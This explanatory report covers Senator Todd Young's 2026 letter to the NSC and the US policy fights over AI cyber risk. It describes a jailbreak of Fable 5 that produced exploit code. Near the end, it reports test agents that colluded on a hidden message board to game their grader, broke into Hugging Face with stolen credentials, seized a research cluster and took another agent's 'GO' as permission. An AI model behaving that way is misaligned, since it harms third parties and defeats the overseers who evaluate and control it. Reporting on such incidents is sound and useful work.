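# Senator Todd Young's September 2026 letter to the White House on AI threats

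## Who Todd Young is and what the National Security Council does

On 24 September 2026 Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and National Security Advisor. Young asked the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that advises the president on security, to hold recurring discussions with AI developers and cybersecurity experts. He warned that attackers could use AI to attack hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, and Targeted News Service carried the announcement from Young's office the same day.

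Talks are a modest request, and Rubio could grant them without any new law. Young has wanted them from the government, in some form, since 2023.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that works toward a goal by taking a series of actions on computers by itself. For example, an agent can move a set of files instead of just explaining how, as a chatbot might. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is a fix for it. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, such as hospitals, power, water and banking.

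Much of the worry about AI and hacking concerns the time between finding a flaw and repairing it. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds described the problem in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November. They wrote that AI can find weaknesses and help attackers use them faster than many organizations can respond, while testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. So an AI-enabled attack, one in which a model does or speeds up part of the work, can succeed with a familiar kind of flaw if the attacker uses it before the patch is installed.

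### From the Marines to the Senate

Young graduated from the Naval Academy in 1995 and became a Marine intelligence officer, according to his office's *Official Bio for U.S. Senator Todd Young* (2025). After leaving the military in 2000, he worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and as a Senate aide, then returned to Indiana to work as a management consultant and lawyer. He won a House seat in 2010, served three terms and entered the Senate in 2017.

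He sits on four committees, including the Commerce Committee, which oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory that houses the government's AI testing unit, and the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. Young also chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. According to NTI's *Senator Todd Young*, Congress charged the commission with reviewing how advances in biotechnology will shape the Defense Department's work. The commission's April 2025 report dealt partly with AI, and the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan took up four of its recommendations, as the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) noted when he introduced a bill on biological data for AI.

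Young's biggest law is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded semiconductor manufacturing in the United States and authorized a large expansion of federal research. He later told the investor Martin Casado, in a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, that the fight over the act had got his colleagues used to the idea that money for the National Science Foundation could be a national security investment. He planned to make the same argument for AI.

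### The AI record, from 2023 on

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" because he thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough, as Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) recounts. Young, Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich organized them with him. Three briefings were followed by nine forums. Young told Casado that at the forums, innovators, entrepreneurs and policymakers talked at long tables without cameras in the room, while senators watched and took notes.

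Young came away believing that AI was not an especially partisan issue and that Congress should regulate it with what he called a "light touch." He preferred rules against harmful conduct that apply regardless of the technology, with exceptions only where someone could make a compelling case. When Casado asked how likely an AI catastrophe was, Young said the chance was low but not zero. He thought the country should hedge against such dangers, and that it should study them properly before doing anything more costly. He expected an unsteady period in the short run, while people worked out countermeasures, and less risk in the long run. He also wanted permanent AI expertise inside the White House for other departments to draw on. These views, together with the events of 2026, may have led him to write the September letter.

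The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as the *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, a nonbinding list of subjects for committees to take up. In a statement in Giant FM's *Following Historic AI Insight Forums Over the Past Year*, Young called it the most comprehensive bipartisan set of AI recommendations the legislative branch had ever issued.

#### Voluntary standards

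The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Young sponsors with Cantwell, follows the light-touch approach. Giant FM's *Sen. Young Praises Commerce Committee Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bills* covered the committee's approval of an earlier version. The two senators reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, with changes to fit the AI Action Plan.

The bill would mainly give a permanent basis in law to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit at NIST that tests AI models. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and standards with companies and federal agencies, and develop performance benchmarks and evaluations. NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department would set up test facilities, some with the national laboratories, where companies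 could check what their systems can and cannot do. They would also build tools for assessing security risks. The rest of the bill covers prizes, public datasets and cooperation with allies.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) reproduces a September 2025 hearing at which Young explained his interest in standards. He complained that American developers faced a fragmented set of rules from foreign governments and US states. He argued that if the United States defined the standards first, exporters such as China would have to meet them to sell to Americans. The witness, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios, agreed to work with him on the bill. On a point relevant to any testing scheme, voluntary or not, Kratsios acknowledged to another senator that the science of evaluating AI models was "certainly not advanced enough" and that people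 were arguing about what to test before they knew how to test it.

#### Guarding the models themselves

Young's other major AI bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, addresses the theft and sabotage of the country's AI, whereas the September letter is about people using AI to attack the country. Young introduced the bill in 2025 with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who also sits on the Intelligence Committee. Kelly connected the two dangers in his office's announcement, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. He argued that because defense and critical infrastructure now use AI, a weakness in the AI is also a weakness in everything that depends on it.

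The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would give the job to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-making agency. The director would first have to identify vulnerabilities specific to advanced AI, and the points in the AI supply chain where an intruder could most help a rival program or most harm an American one. The NSA would then publish defense strategies, which would have to cover protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), vetting staff, controlling network access, and countering espionage. The bill would apply to AI that would pose a grave security threat in the wrong hands, such as a system that matches human experts at cyberattacks or at improving itself.

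To find out what was coming in AI, the NSA director would have to engage with prominent developers and researchers, review the safety frameworks that companies publish, interview experts, host roundtables, and visit the places where companies develop it. Reports to the congressional intelligence committees would be due after 180 and 365 days.

Congress passed a version of this bill in December 2025 as Section 6601 of the annual defense act. Young's office listed the bill among his successes in that act, according to Giant FM's *U.S. Senator Young Votes for Annual Defense Bill to Support Our Military*. The final text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), contains less than the announcement suggests.

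| | Young's bill | Section 6601 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to guard against | Foreign states and other well-resourced actors | Foreign states |
| Talks with AI developers | Required, with interviews, roundtables and site visits | Allowed, "on a voluntary basis" |
| Reports to Congress | After 180 and 365 days | No deadline |
| Publication | Unclassified best practices, and a public version of the final report | Guidance at classified or unclassified levels |

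The NSA still has to write the guidance, but meeting with developers became optional, and the section sets no deadline for telling Congress the results. Nine months later, Young asked the NSC to voluntarily do something close to what he had tried to require of the NSA, this time with attacks on infrastructure in mind.

#### DeepSeek and shared computers

In 2025 Young and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, led a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Five other Republican senators signed. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Budd Urge Commerce Department to Probe DeepSeek AI’s Connections to China* says the senators asked Lutnick to investigate US officials' allegations that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. They also wanted the department to look for hidden access points in Chinese open models, brief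 Congress on its findings, and explain how CAISI would deal with cybersecurity. Finally, they asked whether AI models were helping anyone get around US limits on chip exports.

The CREATE AI Act, which Young reintroduced on 29 April 2026 with Heinrich, Rounds and Cory Booker, is a milder bill. It would establish a National AI Research Resource, a shared stock of data, software and tools for researchers and teachers. Supporters mostly cite competition with China and the needs of universities that cannot afford the computing. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also makes a security argument in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). He argues that scientists outside the companies need the means to evaluate AI models independently.

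#### Voluntary for companies, binding for agencies

Almost every duty in this record falls on a government agency. American AI developers can adopt standards, use test facilities and join discussions voluntarily. Young's smaller proposals of June 2026 also put gathering information first. One would improve federal data on AI and jobs, and another would create a commission on robotics, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Press Releases*.

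One exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which obliges websites to remove certain explicit deepfakes. Young praised the committee's approval of the bill, which fits his preference for banning a particular harm over regulating a technology. He is also much more willing to use compulsion against foreign companies. *Todd Young's AI Playbook* (Strain, 2025) quotes at length an essay in which he called for "a high barrier to entry" for AI and other technology from countries of concern, which is far stricter than anything he has proposed for American developers.

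### The National Security Council and the agencies around it

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947. The president chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy. Jake Sullivan, who then ran the council's staff as President Biden's National Security Advisor, counted it among the changes Americans made to their government's decision-making after the Second World War (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024).

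The council advises the president and coordinates the departments, but it cannot regulate companies. Its influence comes from its closeness to the president and its ability to bring rival departments together until they agree. Much of its ordinary work is therefore convening people, so Young's request fit its usual role.

Rubio holds two posts. On 1 May 2025 President Trump moved Mike Waltz, the first National Security Advisor of his second term, out of the job, nominated him as ambassador to the United Nations, and asked Rubio to fill in while remaining Secretary of State. Only Henry Kissinger, in the 1970s, had held both posts at once before. Gold described the letter as one to the Secretary of State, while Young addressed Rubio as National Security Advisor in his own announcement. The National Security Advisor role is the relevant one for this request because it directs the staff who would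 have to organize the meetings.

Four other bodies share the subject.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also works in the White House. His office advises the president on cybersecurity and tries to keep the agencies to a common strategy. It has no power to regulate companies, and Cairncross has not been asking for any. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that, a week after Young's letter, Cairncross warned against overregulation and urged closer work with industry.

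The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It can give binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly gives hospitals and power companies warnings, advice and technical help. In their November letter, Cantwell and Rounds wanted NIST to write the guidance and standards for defensive AI tools and CISA to get those tools into use, which is roughly how the two agencies divide their work.

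Another problem for cooperation between CISA and private companies was that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act, which has the same initials as the agency, had set up a voluntary process for businesses and the government to exchange information about threats. In April, Congress was still considering whether to renew it.

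The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive military and intelligence systems. Its AI Security Center is assigned to write the Section 6601 guidance. According to Lawfare, the center had no basis in law until the previous year's defense act.

CAISI tests the models and knows more than the others about what a new frontier model can do, but it depends on companies' cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up government reviews of frontier models before release. Those reviews are voluntary, so CAISI still needs companies to cooperate.

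If a new model were very good at finding flaws in hospital software, CAISI might learn this by testing it. CISA has the contacts with hospitals, and the NSA may know which foreign hackers are looking for such a tool. The company that built the model probably knows more about it than any of these agencies. The National Security Council's job is to bring departments together, so it is a sensible place to ask for regular meetings among the agencies and the company, even if it lacks their technical expertise.

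### What a senator's letter can do

Young's letter has no legal force, so Rubio did not have to hold the discussions or reply. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in 2017 that individual members of Congress have no authority to oversee the executive branch unless a chamber or committee has delegated it to them. Agencies may treat their letters as requests. Officials often answer anyway, because members of Congress vote on agency budgets and senators vote on nominees to lead the agencies.

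In their letter about DeepSeek, Young and his colleagues could only urge Lutnick to investigate, whereas the defense act of December 2025 was legally binding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act prohibits the Defense Department from using DeepSeek's systems, apart from case-by-case waivers, and instructs the Director of National Intelligence to have them removed from intelligence networks. The letter may or may not have helped build support for those provisions.

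A bill is thus the strongest tool a senator has, and the hardest to use, because it needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Its wording can also change in the process, as happened with Section 6601.

Hearings are easier to arrange. They put officials on the record, as one did when Kratsios promised to work on Young's bill, and committees can issue subpoenas. But a committee's chair decides what its hearings cover, and the subcommittee Young chairs handles surface transportation, freight and pipelines.

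Congress also controls federal spending. It can pay for a program, refuse to, or attach conditions, such as requiring a report by a certain date. Young does not sit on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, so he would have to persuade its members.

One of a single senator's strongest powers is the "hold," an announced objection to a quick vote on a nominee. It can delay the nominee for weeks or longer, and senators use it in the hope of getting something in return. Senators can place holds on nominees for National Cyber Director and for the heads of CISA and the NSA, who all need Senate approval, but not on the National Security Advisor, whom the president appoints alone. Presidents of both parties have also generally refused to let their National Security Advisors testify to Congress about that job. Senators can question Rubio as Secretary of State, but Young had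 few more direct ways to press for an NSC meeting than writing to him.

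## April to June 2026: the Mythos model and the first White House review order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

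Anthropic held Mythos back because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop people from using the model for attacks. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. In the meantime, to give defenders a head start, it let companies such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems under a program called Project Glasswing. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. The head start might not last long. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason, and other developers were trying to improve the same abilities in their own models.

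Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. More than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement. By 2 June its partners had found over 10,000 more that they rated high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### How Mythos changed the debate in Washington

Until then the Trump administration had mostly described AI as a race with China that regulation might cause the United States to lose. Vice President JD Vance had made that case at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In April 2026, after a White House briefing on the newest models, Vance called the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX in alarm. He told them that such models could launch cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope. *How Anthropic’s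 Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Cairncross and Rubio joined the call. Rubio had therefore heard Vance's warning about hospitals five months before Young wrote to him.

The administration now needed Anthropic but was on bad terms with it. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American business had received before, because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The two sides began talking again because of Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting on 17 April that the White House called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to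 Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

Officials also asked Anthropic to hold off on giving the model to more companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government was worried about a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

Cairncross was in charge of the response, and Bessent thought he was too slow. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports that the two quarreled over who was responsible for what, and that Bessent was worried about infrastructure and the financial system.

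### Two letters on 13 May

Jim Banks, Indiana's other Republican senator, wrote to Bessent, Cairncross, Kratsios, Lutnick and Rubio on 13 May. He praised their handling of Mythos and asked six questions, which his office published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). Several went well beyond cybersecurity. He asked what expertise the government needed to test models for military uses, the ability to do AI research, and the risk that people lose control of them. He also asked what China policy would make sense even if China cheated, and how Congress could help.

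Banks also asked when the government should require companies to hand over models, test results or other security information. He asked which incidents companies should have to report immediately, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company, and what would happen if a company decided to stop cooperating for financial or political reasons. He did not propose a mandate, but he plainly doubted that companies would keep to voluntary agreements. He requested a staff briefing within 60 days.

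On the same day, 35 House members of both parties wrote to Cairncross about a narrower concern that AI would soon produce more vulnerability reports than anyone could handle (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked him to bring agencies and industry together to produce a plan, with CISA leading the work on vulnerabilities and CAISI helping to evaluate models. They wanted the plan to cover how software makers and open-source maintainers would receive and check the reports, discard duplicates and decide what to fix first, as well as what to tell customers when no patch existed or they could not install one quickly.

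The rest of the letter followed from that. The members wanted:

- a protected way to identify the software that the most systems depend on, without publishing "a target map for adversaries"
- free or cheap access to frontier models for defenders, and help for infrastructure operators in testing and installing patches
- rules on which findings to publish and which to share only with the affected companies
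- a way to notice sudden jumps in what models can do, and plans for emergencies such as stolen model weights
- a list of the legal obstacles that Congress would have to remove.

They also asked whether existing law was sufficient for cases where someone might have to patch a system without its owner's consent. They set deadlines of 30 days for a briefing and 45 days for a written answer. In September, Young asked a different White House office for the same kind of gathering, with a much shorter agenda.

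### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

White House staff were meanwhile drafting an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the White House's AI czar, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft too, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

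Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It was unclear at the time what had changed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). One difference is that the draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, while the signed order gives it up to 30.

### What is in Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has two main parts, Section 2 on defending computer systems and Section 3 on new models.

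#### Reviewing new models

Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' ability in cyber operations. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting Cairncross and the president's science adviser, as well as the director of CISA and Defense Department officials. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify on that ground.

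The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which they completed by August but did not publish. The framework was to let a developer ask whether a model in development was covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days under rules protecting the developer's secrets. The developer could also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

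Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports generally described them as a period before public release. If a company shares a model with selected partners before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government gets access before those partners do, and the public may wait much longer.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or approval for developing or releasing a model. The section does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming during the 30 days.

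#### Protecting hospitals, banks and utilities

Most of the defensive work in Section 2 was due within 30 days, by 2 July. The Defense Department and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritize their own cyber defenses. CISA had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and expand programs that provide AI-based defensive tools. It also had to help states, local authorities and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order lists "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of these operators, nearly the same places Vance had worried about in April.

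The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, whose participation was voluntary. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate different groups' scans of the same software, confirm which reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. The House members had asked for a similar arrangement, but with CISA in the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who saw the same arrangement in the leaked draft, found no clear reason for choosing the Treasury and suspected Bessent's influence.

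Other provisions concern grants for tools that detect vulnerabilities, the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, and prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers.

The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that it was unclear how agencies would pay for the extra help to states and local authorities. Even with access to a better model, a rural hospital with an old network and two technicians would still need someone to install the patches.

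The National Security Advisor appears once in the order, on a list of officials CISA had to consult about its directives. The Congressional Research Service also lists the National Security Council among those to be consulted, but the order's text does not mention the council.

### What NSPM-11 gives the NSC to do

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) never names the NSC either. It gives the National Security Advisor three small jobs:

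- receiving reports when an agency grants an exception to keep working with a company that has repeatedly gone against the memorandum's policies
- giving advice on a planned reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on
- reviewing, with three other officials, a joint strategy for managing AI risks in national security agencies before its publication.

A classified annex was due within 90 days, and may assign the council more.

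The memorandum gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until early October to develop partnerships with willing AI companies, which might include sharing intelligence about threats and staging practice attacks. The partnerships are meant to protect the companies' own technology from theft, which was also the subject of Section 6601. Officials would not necessarily learn from them what a new model could do to a power grid. As Secretary of State, Rubio's own assignment on AI threats was to prepare a strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI with allies.

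When Young wrote in September, then, the public documents gave the NSC no responsibility for regular talks with developers about attacks on infrastructure.

### CAISI stops publishing

The order gave the NSA the decision on covered models and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, which had reportedly been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

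Ted Budd, who had led the DeepSeek letter with Young, complained to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. His letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) relies on the Journal's report as evidence of the halt. Budd did not object to the NSA's new role and agreed that the government had to guard against foreign adversaries stealing American technology or disrupting its infrastructure. He argued that the two agencies should work together, and that outside researchers and companies benefit from seeing what CAISI learns. His best example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models they might otherwise have adopted. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

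The qualification is sensible because exact instructions for breaking into a hospital network should stay secret, but a hospital choosing software would be much worse off if it could no longer read that a particular model was insecure. Budd's wording left officials free to decide which information to keep secret.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking.

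Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code demonstrating an attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials referred Jassy to Bessent, who heard the same day about the jailbreak and Jassy's concern about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

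The next day, a Friday, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Lutnick's formal letter arrived just after 5 p.m. and required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under the government's export rules, giving a foreigner access counts as an export even inside the United States, so the restriction covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

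Lutnick's use of export controls was, according to Herrera and Nolan, the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. It came ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. The disclaimer did not prevent Lutnick from using export controls, because it covers only what Section 3 of the order authorizes.

Distrust had been growing before the jailbreak. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic told them that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government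 asked.

#### How serious was the jailbreak?

The evidence Anthropic published suggests that the jailbreak was not very dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models and the tasks. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

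The government's broader worry was more reasonable. Fable contained the same model as Mythos, and only the safeguards kept the public from using its full abilities. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it relied on several layers of defense to make serious ones rare and difficult.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the suspension was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written the export laws for software that people use over the internet. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority and technical criteria, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

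#### How it ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, which returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public learned this from Anthropic, the company whose product CAISI had tested, which is an example of the problem Budd complained about.

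The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to join the Treasury's clearinghouse. The company began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Jailbreaks would be rated by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find.

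OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Two leading American developers had restricted new models under government pressure within a month of an order that relied on voluntary cooperation.

### The argument over a voluntary scheme

The administration's main reason for keeping reviews voluntary was competition with China. Trump said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead, and the order attributes that lead partly to a refusal to burden the industry with rules. Sacks also thought people were exaggerating the danger. He did not see Mythos as an existential threat, provided companies used such tools to strengthen their defenses.

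Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favored the order, conceded that a company taking part would release its models later than one that stayed out. They also relayed an objection from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that opposes heavy regulation. Chilson doubted that CAISI could keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. The cut from 90 days to 30 shortened the delay but gave reviewers less time for each model.

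Other critics thought the scheme was too weak. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the reviews could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or 30 days was too short. Banks had asked about the first possibility in May.

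Frazier and Rozenshtein raised a different objection. Writing in May, when the order appeared to have been abandoned, they warned that without a settled process the government would deal with companies through back channels and then overreact in an emergency. Trump signed the order a week later, but its review framework was not due until August, and the Fable affair in June bore out their warning before then.

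Mandatory testing might not have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic had already worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. But the government had no agreed way of deciding how bad a jailbreak had to be before it stepped in, and a call from Jassy was enough to set off a shutdown. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures that applied to every frontier developer.

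## July to mid-September 2026: AI agents break out of tests and the review rules stay secret

On 16 July 2026, while officials were still writing the rules for the voluntary reviews, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know whose model the attacker was using. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

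### What the agents were supposed to do

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone.

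Many of the tasks were impossible because the vulnerability did not offer a way in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked.

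### From a message board to a break-in

Since May, agents in earlier training runs had been leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplies software packages. One OpenAI team noticed the notes in late May. But the managers who dealt with an outage of that service in early July did not know about the notes or see why they mattered. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages.

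METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July. The first message was a request for help with an impossible task.

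Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found the flags. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group information.

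On 10 July an agent looking for material on similar tests found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. But the agents could follow a failed attempt with another very quickly, and enough attempts succeeded to get them into several parts of the company's network. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company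 found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Other agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

### Why they did it

In July OpenAI said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. After reading the agents' messages and written reasoning, METR concluded instead that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they could calculate the flags anyway. OpenAI's August account includes both motives.

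METR's version is more worrying because an agent that attacked only to get the answers could stop once it had them. These agents already had what they needed to pass and continued for days. Many also recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning.

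METR's findings have some limits. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR said any removals important to its conclusions were noted.

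### Anthropic finds its own cases

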